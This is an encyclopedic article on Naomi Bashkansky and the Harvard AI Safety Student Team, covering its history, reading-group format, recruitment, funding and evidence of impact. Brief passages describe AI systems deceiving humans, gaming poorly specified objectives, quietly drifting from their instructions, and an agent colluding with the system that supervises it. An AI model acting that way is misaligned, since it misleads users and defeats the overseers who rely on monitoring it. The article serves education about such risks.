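# Naomi Bashkansky and the Harvard AI Safety Student Team

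## Naomi Bashkansky's part in the Harvard group

Naomi Bashkansky is an AI researcher who helped run the Harvard AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and directed its technical programmes as an undergraduate in the class of 2025. AISST is a group of undergraduates and graduate students who study and research the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and teach newcomers. It began in 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and had taken its present name by March 2024. Bashkansky did not found the group, and other people ran most of its early programmes. She went on to work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and in July 2026 she moved to Conduit, a startup that is trying to turn brain activity into text.

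AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A large part of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Developers train a modern system on data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so they cannot look up what it will do in a new situation. Interpretability, the branch that interests Bashkansky most, is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Most of Bashkansky's work at AISST was field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and training them.

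The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard writes in *Our Mission* that its purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI "through research, education, and capacity building". The students start from a forecast, which they attribute to many experts, that AI will match humans in every domain within one or two decades. They fear that malicious users could design worse chemical or biological weapons with such systems, and that people could hand so many decisions to machines that they lose the ability to steer events.

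### How the group began and grew

Alexander (Xander) Davies, of the class of 2023, founded HAIST in the spring of 2022. He told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that he had begun doing machine-learning research and come across arguments that increasingly powerful AI systems might endanger humanity. He wanted "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had" when he first took an interest in the subject. Most of the first members were already considering a career in alignment. By March 2023 Davies was the group's director and Max Nadeau, another senior, was his deputy.

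The group began with about 15 Harvard and MIT students who met once a week to read alignment papers, according to the organisers' late 2022 report, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. MIT AI Alignment is the sister group at MIT. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported 35 members from the two universities and roughly 50 other students in an introductory fellowship, a weekly reading group for newcomers. In *Strategic Planning*, a Harvard Magazine profile published a year later, Nina Pasquini wrote that Bashkansky was doing research and reading groups alongside about 60 other undergraduate and graduate students.

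The figures count different groups of people, so the apparently fast rise from 15 to 60 in under two years is not a reliable measure of growth. The first two figures include MIT students. Pasquini's covers everyone who conducts research or reading groups at the Harvard office, and it may include the kind of newcomers the Crimson counted separately. If the Crimson's two figures are added together, the group had about 85 participants in 2023, and the 60 in 2024 could even be a decline. The figures do support the claim that a weekly paper-reading circle had become a sizeable student organisation within a year.

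By March 2024 AISST had its own office at the corner of Church and Brattle Streets, with money from a philanthropic donor. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has supported the Harvard and MIT groups through a nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). But Harvard had not officially recognised AISST as a student organisation by then, so the group itself gave out titles such as "director of technical programs". These titles are best read as descriptions of what a student did there, and the descriptions of Bashkansky's work are fairly specific.

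### From the weekly socials to the technical programmes

Bashkansky's earliest recorded job in the group was organising weekly socials at the HAIST office in the autumn of 2022. The *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes them as events where people new to alignment mingled with more experienced people.

When a reader asked beneath the report which activities members should put first, one organiser ranked social events last and added that they did not matter much to him or her. The report's authors were more positive about the setting. They thought the office had led to many more conversations among members, and between members and newcomers, than would have happened without it, and they attributed part of MAIA's trouble keeping students to the lack of such a place. The socials were one of the regular occasions for those conversations, though nobody seems to have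 measured what came of them.

According to the same document, other people organised the larger programmes that term. Sam Marks organised the introductory fellowship, Oam Patel the scheme that paired students with research mentors, and Eric Michaud a reading group at MIT on the science of deep learning. Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran two retreats. More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week. An organiser who answered questions under the report recalled that every facilitator (section leader) in that autumn's introductory fellowship, apart from Davies, was a PhD student or worked full-time on AI safety. If the organiser remembered correctly, Bashkansky, who was in her second year of college, did not lead a section either.

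Bashkansky's profile on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers publish, lists the report among her own posts, so the credit for the socials comes from a document she helped to write. The report is a self-assessment that opens with the words "We help organize" and ends with appeals for mentors and a pointer to jobs at CBAI, so its authors had an interest in making the groups look worth joining. That is no reason to doubt a line about who ran the weekly socials, which dozens of people could have corrected. The authors also describe their own failures at some length, including high drop-out at MIT and organisers who did not know who was doing what. But an outside reader should discount their verdicts on how well the programmes worked.

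On 16 December 2022, a student who had just been admitted to Harvard asked on LessWrong which college would best prepare someone for technical alignment work. Bashkansky replied as a sophomore "who's helping run HAIST". She thought MIT's classes were somewhat better preparation for alignment, though more time-consuming, and advised the student to put at least a little effort into applying to MIT, Stanford and perhaps Harvey Mudd College. She disagreed that Harvard was inflexible. In her experience a short email to the professor was enough to get around a prerequisite, and she was taking a graduate course herself that semester. She offered to introduce the student to alignment students at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and to the people in HAIST if the student chose Harvard. Her reply is the only surviving example of her recruiting in her own words from those months.

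Her move into a senior post is harder to date. The LessWrong profile lists her as Technical Director of the Harvard AI Safety Team, the group's old name, but gives no date for the role. When the Crimson wrote about the group in March 2023, it named only Davies and Nadeau as leaders. By March 2024, when she was a junior, she was AISST's director of technical programmes, so she probably took the post between those dates.

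Harvard Magazine lists two duties for the role. She co-ran a semester-long introductory reading group on technical AI safety research, with one or more people the article does not name. She also led a weekend machine-learning course for members with less technical backgrounds, who needed the skills before they could take on research. The course met a need the organisers had identified in late 2022, when they listed among their mistakes teaching too much introductory programming at the expense of machine-learning engineering. It is not documented whether Bashkansky started the course for that reason or inherited it from someone else. Within about a year and a half, she had gone from hosting the group's socials to sharing responsibility for its technical teaching.

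### Her reasons

Bashkansky first came across the idea of superhuman AI at 12 and saw it as an interesting notion from the internet, according to *00后天才少女官宣，已离开openAI加入脑机接口创企* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 that paraphrases her blog and X posts. Her view changed at 18, in her first year at Harvard, when a course introduced her to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and she read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people. She therefore had some interest in the subject before she took on any known role in HAIST, so her becoming a safety researcher may not be due to the group alone.

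In the 2024 profile, she told Harvard Magazine that the models of the day were "not so scary", but that in 5, 10 or 15 years they could become more agentic, meaning able to make decisions and act on their own. At that point, she said, one has to ask "how do we make sure that AI is not deceiving humans?" If a system can mislead the people who question it, its answers are poor evidence of what it is doing. An interpretability method would give them a second source of evidence by examining the system's internal workings.

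Agents arrived at the early end of her range or before it, and the concern she described as a matter for the next decade is now the subject of research projects. *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page listing projects for fellows of the research training programme MATS, includes work on the oversight of autonomous coding agents and on possible collusion between an agent and the system that supervises it.

She was also doing research on a milder version of the problem. In the autumn of 2023 she worked with Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard professor of computer science, and the graduate student Kenneth Li on how well chatbots keep to their instructions over time. They graphed how the chatbots gradually began to ignore their instructions, with no sign to the user. A user who relies on an instruction that the chatbot no longer follows is misled, whether or not the chatbot intended it. Wattenberg told the magazine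 that the work was valuable because it replaced anecdotes with quantities. The project was separate from AISST, although Bashkansky was one of the group's organisers.

In the December 2022 comment, Bashkansky predicted that Boston and Cambridge would become an alignment hub within a couple of years, adding "I intend to help make it one". She cited HAIST, MAIA, CBAI and various independent researchers in the area. That was a thin base, since HAIST and MAIA were student groups and CBAI was a nonprofit that was only then hiring, and the comment reads more as a statement of purpose than as a forecast. A hub also has to keep people after they graduate, and the one fellow organiser whose later career bears directly on her story now works in the San Francisco Bay Area.

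### The conversation with Gabriel Wu

That organiser is Gabriel Wu, also of the class of 2025. He told Harvard Magazine about a 2023 conversation with Bashkansky about their careers. Wu had said he could not see himself leaving his current path, which was leading towards academia and away from more hands-on safety work. As he remembers it, Bashkansky acknowledged that academia might be more comfortable, or that another subject might interest him more, but said it was "your duty as one of the few people in the world" with the power to make change to do so.

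Bashkansky's reasoning for this rests on an empirical claim and a moral one. Talented computer science students at one of the world's leading universities were starting their careers just as machine learning was developing very fast, which gave them an unusual chance to influence its direction. She held that such a chance creates an obligation strong enough to override comfort and curiosity. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, or accept both and still doubt that they count against academia, since her own work on drifting instructions was with a professor and a graduate student.

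By March 2024 Wu was AISST's director and planned a career in AI safety. He is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, according to his MATS mentor biography. Bashkansky may have changed his mind, but he could also have been coming round anyway, in a group whose members talked about these risks every week and in a year when chatbots were in the news every day. Wu is not quoted as saying that the conversation decided anything. He described it about a year later, to a reporter writing about Bashkansky, to show what his friend was like ("such a Naomi thing to say").

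The remembered conversation between Bashkansky and Wu is decent evidence that she pressed her fellow students to treat AI safety as a duty, and did so often enough for one of them to find it typical of her. It cannot establish her counterfactual effect on Wu, the term people in field-building use for the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it, because it doesn't show where he would have gone had they never spoken.

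### OpenAI and Conduit

Bashkansky took leave from Harvard in January 2025 and joined OpenAI's alignment team as a resident, 智东西 reports. She stayed for about 18 months. Besides her research, she helped make internal training material on artificial general intelligence for new staff, worked on the company's alignment research blog, and advised the AI Resilience division of the OpenAI Foundation.

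In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), published on her website on 4 August, she announced that she had resigned from OpenAI on 23 July and had started the next day as a "Founding Researcher" at Conduit. CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy* describes her as a co-founder in one sentence and as a founding researcher in others. Founding researcher is the correct title, because she names two other people, Rio and Clem, as the co-founders in her announcement.

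Conduit builds what Bashkansky calls thought-to-text models. A device records a person's brain activity without surgery while they do something such as writing, and the model learns to use the recording to predict text close in meaning to what they wrote. Bashkansky reports that each doubling of the hours of data improves the match between the model's predictions and their targets by about the same amount. She compares the present stage to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and predicts that within a couple of years thought will be the main way people communicate with their AI systems.

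She gives three reasons for the move: the audacity of the vision, the people, and the fun of the problems. Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text* quotes her on the problems. At OpenAI, she wrote, "you can only work on a narrow slice of The Problem", and even there the existing architecture constrains the researcher, whereas at Conduit "it's all greenfield". She wrote that the vision "builds towards a more human future" and estimated that the company could be worth more than a trillion dollars if it came to read from and write to the brain in general.

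This explanation of her career choice differs noticeably from what she told Wu three years earlier. She now openly includes enjoyment and freedom, which she had asked him to put second, among her reasons. The two explanations may still be consistent. Bashkansky argues that a direct link to the brain would make AI an extension of people instead of a replacement for them, and she likes that the plan literally keeps a human in the loop. Someone who believes that could see Conduit as a way to reduce the loss of control that AISST's members fear. But a better channel between a person and an AI system does not by itself make the system pursue the goals that person intends, which is the aim of alignment research as usually defined.

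## How the group taught and recruited students

Nearly everything known about HAIST's teaching comes from self-assessments by the students who ran it. They wrote them partly to get other universities to copy the model. Nobody outside the groups seems to have checked the attendance counts or the surveys.

### Dinner, silent reading and discussion

In its first term, the spring of 2022, HAIST met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 pm. The organisers served dinner and handed out printed papers. Members read in silence for about half of the meeting, then discussed what they had read. Davies, who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum as Xander123, explained that having no homework made it very easy to turn up, and that it felt productive to sit in a room where everyone was reading. Reading during the meeting also ensured that everyone in the discussion had read the material.

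The organisers admitted people who were considering a career in alignment. They individually emailed students they knew were interested, and nearly all of them joined. Members therefore took the subject seriously, although some knew much more about it than others.

A new group elsewhere could not simply copy this approach. HAIST followed a full semester of outreach about threats to humanity's survival, which included free copies of *The Precipice* (philosopher Toby Ord's book on the subject), reading groups and weekly dinners. The organisers gave that outreach much of the credit for their success. They also doubted that the meetings would have worked without a few leaders who knew the field well enough to pick good papers each week.

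### Adapting the AGISF curriculum

Organisers in Cambridge, England, had found that their reading group for future researchers did not suit beginners. Newcomers could not follow the discussions of technical papers and did not return, and the regulars kept having to explain the same basics. The organisers worked with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student in Cambridge, on a curriculum that became AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). HAIST ran an AGISF group in the spring of 2022 in the usual way, with readings at home and a discussion afterwards.

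For the autumn, HAIST and MAIA rebuilt the course around their own meeting format, in which students did all the reading during meetings. To make time for this, they lengthened each meeting from an hour and a half to two hours and spread the material over ten weeks instead of seven. Total meeting time rose from 10.5 hours to 20, but students' workload grew by less, because AGISF participants had also been reading at home.

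In a typical meeting, everyone read the first text and discussed it, then did the same with the second. The slowest readers took about one and a half times as long as the fastest, so the organisers printed further readings for people who finished early. Discussions that ran over took time from the next text. Sam Marks, who organised the fellowship, wrote a guide for facilitators with suggested discussion times and advice on which readings to drop.

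The version they published after the term was shorter, with eight two-hour meetings. According to *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, it also left out projects, governance and inverse reinforcement learning (working out what someone wants from how they behave), and few of its readings took longer than 20 minutes. Marks and Davies thought that reading in the room had improved comprehension, discussion and energy. But they were comparing it with the spring group, which had different students, so this is only an informed impression. They did not know whether the format would work online. By the summer of 2025, AISST was asking its online groups to read for about an hour beforehand and meet for an hour, while its in-person groups still read together.

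### Facilitators, trial readings and topics

The organisers recruited most of the facilitators over the summer, and all but one had done research on their group's topic. The organisers believed that this experience improved the discussions and gave the programme credibility. That is plausible, but finding such facilitators is also the hardest part of the model to reproduce. An organiser from the University of Southern California, commenting on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, asked what a group without such people should do about research projects. One of the Harvard and MIT organisers advised against starting a research programme without mentors, because badly supervised projects can put students off the whole subject, and recommended teaching machine-learning skills instead.

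The organisers also tested the readings. They watched how the sections that met early in the week responded, and if a text was poorly received, they tried to replace it before later sections reached it. Sometimes they deliberately gave sections different readings. They published no results from these trials. Each section had about ten people and a different facilitator, so only a large difference between two texts would have been noticeable.

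Specification gaming, one of the topics students liked best, happens when an AI system satisfies a poorly specified objective without doing what its designer intended. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt, for example, could cover the camera. In goal misgeneralization, the reward may be sensible, but the system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one only during training. A game-playing program trained on levels where the coin is always at the far right may learn to run right, and will then run past a coin placed elsewhere.

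The interpretability readings covered ways to look for such problems inside a model. Topics included circuits, which are connected parts of a network that perform a recognisable task, and causal tracing, in which researchers alter a model's internal values to see which ones an answer depends on. Another reading covered superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. This makes interpretability difficult because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

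### Who stayed and who left

More than 230 people applied for the introductory fellowship at Harvard and MIT in the autumn of 2022. The groups enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly sections. About 60 of those enrolled (46%) were still attending when the organisers wrote their report near the end of term.

The two governance reading groups kept 14 of their 15 participants. A reader who ran a similar programme at Stanford suspected that these were mostly people already committed to AI governance, and wondered whether ten was too many for one section. Both suggestions fit the figures. The governance groups averaged seven or eight people, few enough to make an absence easier to notice. But with only 15 participants, the retention rate is weak evidence of what a larger governance programme would have achieved.

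The organisers reported that MIT lost a much higher share of its students than Harvard, but they gave no separate figures. They suggested that MAIA had started too late in the term, that fewer groups of friends had joined together, and that MIT students might dislike reading groups. MAIA also had no office and met in classrooms across campus, while nearly all of HAIST's meetings took place in one comfortable room with food.

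Another explanation was the order of the curriculum. Many participants named the recent interpretability work as their favourite part of the fellowship, but it came only in weeks 7 and 8, after many others had left. This cannot explain why MIT did worse, since both universities used the same readings. It is also unclear how much teaching this material earlier would have helped, because the praise came only from people who had stayed long enough to see it.

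The same problem affects the group's survey. Participants in the Harvard sections rated the programme 8.6 out of 10, and their average rating of how seriously they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 at the start to 7.4 at the end. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* says that part of the rise probably came from selection, because about 40% of participants dropped out, and only about 45% answered the first survey and 65% the second. If the first survey was representative and the people who later left had started at 3, those who stayed would have started at about 5.8, and their real increase would be 1.6 points instead of 2.7. Drop-out alone could explain the whole rise only if those who left had started below 1, which is hard to believe of people who had applied for the course. The fellowship therefore probably raised interest among those who finished it, but by less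 than the survey averages suggest.

### Recruiting through classes and friends

HAIST and MAIA advertised where they expected to find strong technical students. They posted on the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and wrote to degree programmes and student societies. They then asked well-connected members to recommend the fellowship to people they knew from problem-set groups and shared interests, preferably by direct message. Davies worked hard on the wording of the emails and adjusted it for each audience.

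When recruiting, the organisers presented alignment mainly as a set of unusual and interesting problems that were also extremely important. They hoped this would attract people with a wider range of motives than a purely ethical appeal would. Once the programme was running, they gave extra attention to participants who were both enthusiastic and skilled, and introduced them to professional researchers. Two retreats that term brought together 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

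The strategy attracted many applications, and the organisers had to spend more time on the introductory fellowship than they had planned. They later decided that this was also a mistake, because experienced members had too little to do. Recruiting through friends also favours people who already know someone in the group, a drawback the organisers did not discuss. The group's contacts have since broadened. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* recommends AISST's fellowships to law students as one of the first places to start.

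### Whether the training could speed up AI

A student who joins because the problems are interesting may go on to work on making AI more powerful, known as capabilities research. HAIST's founders acknowledged this risk when they announced the group. By the end of 2022, an organiser had written in the comments under *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that many of the people their research programme attracted were excited about AI but did not care much about safety.

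The organiser answered that AGISF opens with several weeks on safety, so people who are not interested in it can leave before the technical material begins, and that most of that material would not help anyone build stronger systems. The organiser also saw some value in attracting such people, since a few who would otherwise have worked on capabilities might change their minds.

If this is right, the course was working as intended when some of the students dropped out in the autumn. But nobody recorded why people left. The argument also conflicts with the organisers' plan to reduce drop-out by moving the popular technical readings earlier, because that keeps more of the people who would have left over the safety readings.

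The reply is also weaker for the programmes that taught practical skills, such as the machine-learning bootcamp planned for January 2023 or the weekend course that Bashkansky later led, because those skills are useful for any kind of AI work. But Harvard already teaches machine learning to its undergraduates, so a student group adds little to the number of people with these skills. Its influence on what students want to do is probably more important. A student who becomes convinced that AI will transform the world, but not that it is dangerous, has a good reason to go and build it, and this could still happen after several weeks of safety readings.

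### The coding alternative

The organiser from Southern California had asked about another curriculum, ML Safety Scholars. Students need some machine-learning skill before they start it. Instead of having conceptual discussions, they do coding projects and read published papers on topics such as robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs) and anomaly detection. The Southern California group had combined it with AGISF, and its students seemed to like the coding assignments best. But AGISF had the stronger arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity this century, and many of the group's members were still unconvinced of that.

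The organiser who replied for Harvard and MIT said they had not considered ML Safety Scholars, though they probably should have, because they had been sorting their programmes by whether they required coding. The organiser agreed that ML Safety Scholars looked better for preparing people to do research. It is also a bigger commitment. A related course, *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, required five hours a week of recorded lectures and homework. According to its description, it overlaps little with AGISF, so a student could usefully take both.

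The Boston groups have mostly taught coding separately from their reading groups. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes a coding bootcamp that MAIA runs with CBAI outside term, in which students learn to build and study modern networks until they can reproduce published papers. The introductory fellowship is still a reading group.

### The programmes in 2026

AISST now runs separate eight-week introductions to technical safety and to policy. The *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* for spring 2026 kept the two-hour meetings with a meal and expected participants to know the basics of machine learning. Its facilitators are members with research experience, including older undergraduates, so the requirements for facilitators are somewhat lower than in 2022. AISST reports over a hundred applicants each semester and accepts around half. These figures may be old, since the description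 that gives them lists autumn 2023 as the latest completed round.

The policy course had 15 people in 2022 and has since grown well beyond that. AISST also reports more than 100 applicants in the past for this course, the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, and a similar acceptance rate. Earlier fellows include students from Harvard's law, government and business schools. Fellows discuss whether governments should pause AI development, seek American dominance or cooperate internationally, and how well US controls on chip exports have worked. Students normally become full members of AISST by completing either fellowship. In 2025 the group had around 95 members, who met weekly to discuss research and policy proposals.

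An eight-week fellowship began at MIT in the last week of September 2026. Sections meet in MAIA's office and still have about ten people, but each now has two facilitators. The two groups hold a joint weekend workshop every semester, where students have built transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch and tried to replicate papers.

The popular technical material has moved less than the organisers intended. MIT AI Alignment's summer curriculum, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), covers specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in the second and third weeks, not counting the self-paced introduction to machine learning. Interpretability comes in the sixth of eight weeks, about as far through the course as in 2022.

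MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has clearly recovered from its difficult first term. It reports more than 300 active members, over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace and 43 papers by members and alumni. It does not define an active member, and 300 is surprisingly high for a group whose board reviews every membership application. The figure may include fellows and regular visitors, so it is not directly comparable with AISST's 95.

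### Harvard's first AI safety course

For its first three years, the group also filled a gap in the university's teaching. In March 2024, Wu told Harvard Magazine that no Harvard class addressed the issue "in the way that we think of it". Some courses covered ethical questions about AI, but students said these did not always engage with the latest research and policy proposals. Bashkansky said the field had changed greatly in five years, which makes it hard to keep a formal syllabus current.

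In the autumn of 2025, Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, taught a graduate course on AI safety. Students needed to be comfortable with proofs and probability and able to train a basic neural network (Barak, 2025, *CS 2881R*). The weekly lectures covered attacks on models, deception, interpretability, economic effects and military uses. At most lectures, a group of students presented its own small experiment.

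The course received interest forms from 274 people, who had to reproduce a finding on emergent misalignment to be considered. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The course enrolled 65 students, who later recreated a published result and wrote a research paper. In the official evaluation by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS, 2025), the 35 students who gave an overall rating averaged 4.43 out of 5, against a department mean of 3.99. The class was small and highly selected, so the score does not prove that the format would suit everyone.

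About three weeks into the term, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak called the course a "tasting menu" that could not go deeply into any topic, and worried that students learned less when the lectures became too philosophical. He also acknowledged a potential conflict of interest. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI than from elsewhere, although he had booked several from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent research groups.

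The course offers students supervised research and academic credit, which the fellowship cannot. The fellowship is a better first step for most undergraduates, because they lack the preparation for the course, and the course's head teaching assistant doubted that it would have gone as well as an undergraduate class. At least one of AISST's organisers, Jay, enrolled. He hoped to learn about threats he might have overlooked, according to *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*.

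## University AI safety groups since 2022 and the evidence of their effect

HAIST was among the first of a wave of AI safety student groups. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that such groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over the past year and a half. Three years later the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps students start new groups, counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities.

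The figure of 37 leaves out Europe and every American university below the top 100, so the real growth from 20 was probably larger. The figure of 20 is also uncertain, because the same article mentions "dozens" of clubs that Open Philanthropy had helped support in a single year. By autumn 2025, Kairos, the nonprofit that now funds most of these groups, described a worldwide network of nearly 100, up from a few dozen a year earlier.

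Some groups seem to have closed. The Post listed New York University among the campuses with a group in 2023, and an organiser from the University of Southern California was comparing curricula with HAIST in late 2022. Both universities are on the Seeding Initiative's 2026 list of strong schools without a group. The initiative compiled its data by hand and may have missed a small club, but a group that depends on two or three students can easily close when they graduate.

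The Seeding Initiative's founders believe that many capable students would start a group if someone asked them and helped with the work. They look for these students on LinkedIn, Discord and Reddit, interview them briefly, and help them find co-organisers and apply for funding.

### Who pays for the groups

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the Harvard and MIT groups through CBAI. Most of its grant records include the month of the previous grant, so readers can estimate the dates of undated grants.

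| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Probably February 2023 | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and teaching, including support for the Harvard and MIT groups |
| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | Lease of office space for HAIST |
| Probably December 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA |

The four grants come to about $2.26 million, although part of Open Philanthropy's first one went to other CBAI work. Open Philanthropy also gave CBAI $78,000 for a workshop for organisers from university AI groups. Its grant for the lease paid for the kind of comfortable room that HAIST's organisers had credited with keeping students. Its next grant was for Harvard students alone. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records the last and largest grant, the only one that covered the running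 costs of both groups.

Organisers elsewhere could apply to the University Organizer Fellowship. Open Philanthropy (2024) put the fellowship's total at about $5.87 million for 2022 to 2024. That sum also covers groups devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has sent many people into AI safety.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed this programme and passed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos. It said that its opinion of the groups had not changed, but that organisers needed more active support than it had been giving. Kairos already had experience of providing such support. According to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, Open Philanthropy had given the organisation $886,285 in October 2024 for advising, workshops and mentorship.

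Kairos combined money and mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. A new group first receives $500, and its organisers then draft a longer-term budget with an experienced mentor. They pay for meals and rooms with a card that has a spending limit, instead of receiving a grant into their own bank accounts. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos promised that groups would get about as much money as before.

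Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for its next two years (Kairos, 2026). Much of that money will go to other work, including the research mentorship programme SPAR and an incubator for new organisations. Few of the new groups are likely to start with resources close to those of AISST, so AISST's results are a poor guide to what a typical Pathfinder group will achieve.

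### The 2023 career survey

Supporters of university groups often cite a survey that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team ran in 2023. An open-ended question asked people to list the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) reports that 82 of 329 respondents (25%) named a university group, more than any other influence. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came second with 20%.

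The respondents worked at AI companies and at research, policy and field-building organisations, or were promising people early in their careers. All of them were already working on preventing global catastrophes or seemed fairly likely to do so. Their answers are evidence of how people who reached the field remember getting there, but not of what share of a group's members reach it, because the team did not survey students who attended for a semester and then went into unrelated careers.

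The Seeding Initiative cites the result as an argument for more AI safety groups, but most of the groups that respondents had in mind were probably effective altruism groups. AI safety groups only began to spread in 2022, and many people with an established career in 2023 had left university before then. Two of the life stories that Bergal published with the survey mention effective altruism groups, at Oxford and the University of Queensland. An organiser who helped set up CBAI argues in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that AI safety groups generally do better than effective altruism groups, at least for someone who could run either kind well, but the organiser was drawing on only a few months' experience.

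Bergal openly says that her team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. But the question about influences was unprompted, which makes it harder for a funder to steer people towards its own grantees.

Another of Bergal's stories is about HAIST. A student called Adam had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect it in his lifetime. He joined HAIST's reading group, made most of his close friends there, and met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, at one of its retreats. He then trained at Redwood through MATS, took time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since. Each step depended on someone he had met or a programme he had heard about, so the group very likely mattered to him. But Bergal chose people whose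 work she rates highly, so she would not have come across a student whom the same retreat did not interest.

### Georgia Tech's placements

Placement counts are closer to a checkable result. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative (2026) reports that more than 15 of its members obtained paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the 2025–26 academic year, which its organisers call an outlier. The group accepted about 170 people into its introductory fellowships over the two semesters and has 50 to 100 active members.

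The organisers give most of the credit to concentrating on a few people. They look for unusually capable and reliable fellows, recommend them for research projects, send them to workshops and tell them they would make good organisers. The leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers. One organiser had dinner with a student named Parv and recruited him to the team within about a week. Parv later completed the Astra fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. The organisers also think that punctual events and typo-free publicity matter more than most groups realise, because the group competes with prestigious employers for the same students.

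Only two of the roughly 40 people who joined the group's self-study cohorts in machine-learning engineering still work with the group. The organisers expect only two of the six research projects they mentored themselves to produce something publishable. Half of the participants in the technical fellowship and about 15% of those in the policy fellowship left before the end, similar to the pattern at Harvard and MIT in 2022. Many fellows did not do the reading at home, so the organisers are thinking of moving it back into the sessions, as HAIST did.

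The organisers also write that nearly all the members who went on to competitive fellowships, or who are likely to stay in the field, showed an interest in AI safety early on. They give this as a reason to spend time on such people. But people with an early interest are also the most likely to have found another way into the field, so the group may not have caused all 15 placements.

### People who would have come anyway

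Self-selection makes a group's effect hard to measure, since people join partly because they already lean towards the career it promotes. Suppose, as an invented example, that Group A and Group B each spend $200,000 and each correctly report that ten members took jobs in AI safety. If eight of Group A's ten would have taken such jobs anyway, the group added two people, at $100,000 each. If only two of Group B's ten would have, it added eight, at $25,000 each.

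Even the smaller number may be too high when places are scarce. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. A student who gets one of those places with a group's help usually displaces another applicant, so the field gains the difference between their contributions rather than a whole extra researcher. This applies less to people who start new organisations or fill posts that would otherwise stay empty.

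Kairos has tried harder than most to deal with the problem. It used an AI agent to search for past participants who now work full-time in AI safety, checked the matches by hand and found about 80. It believes that a large share of them work in the field mainly because of its programmes. It bases this on surveys of participants before and after the programmes, and on many of them having been involved with no other AI safety programme.

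The search probably missed some people, as Kairos says, so 80 may well be too low a count of those who entered the field. It is much less certain as an estimate of Kairos's effect, because people who used only its programmes could have used another organisation's if Kairos had not existed. The count also covers both SPAR, which trains researchers directly, and Pathfinder, which supports the people who run groups, so there is no separate figure for university groups. A job in the field is also not always a gain for safety, and a reader of the announcement raised the familiar worry that such training helps AI companies move faster.

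### Papers and opinions at Harvard

AISST members released more than 24 technical papers and policy works after 1 June 2024, according to *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024). Some undergraduates played a large part. Rowan Wang, of the class of 2027, contributed to a method that interrupts a language model when its internal activity starts to look harmful. Carson Ezell was a first author of a paper arguing that outside auditors need access to a model's inner workings, and Cole Salvador was the sole author of a report on government licensing of large AI projects.

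But many of the authors were doctoral students, postdocs or professional researchers. Two of them, Samuel Marks and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, together account for nine of the roughly 25 works. Marks, a former postdoc, was working at Anthropic by then, and Verdun was a postdoc at Harvard. Three of Verdun's papers deal with uncertainty in machine learning, mainly for MRI scans. This is useful work, but it has little to do with the catastrophic risks in AISST's mission statement. The list is good evidence that AISST's members included serious researchers from whom undergraduates could learn, though most of the research would probably have existed without the group.

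That summer Wu and AISST's deputy director, Nikola Jurković, also published a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates. Forty per cent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a similar share expected AI to surpass humans in almost every respect within 30 years.

About 130 of the 326 respondents (40%) agreed. Even if they included all of the roughly 60 students active at AISST that spring, about 70 students outside the group shared the concern. Students worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, so the share among all undergraduates could be lower than 40%. The result does not show that AISST spread the concern, because there is no earlier survey to compare it with and ChatGPT had been out for more than a year. The result suggests that the group was recruiting among students who were already fairly receptive, which makes self-selection more of a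 problem.

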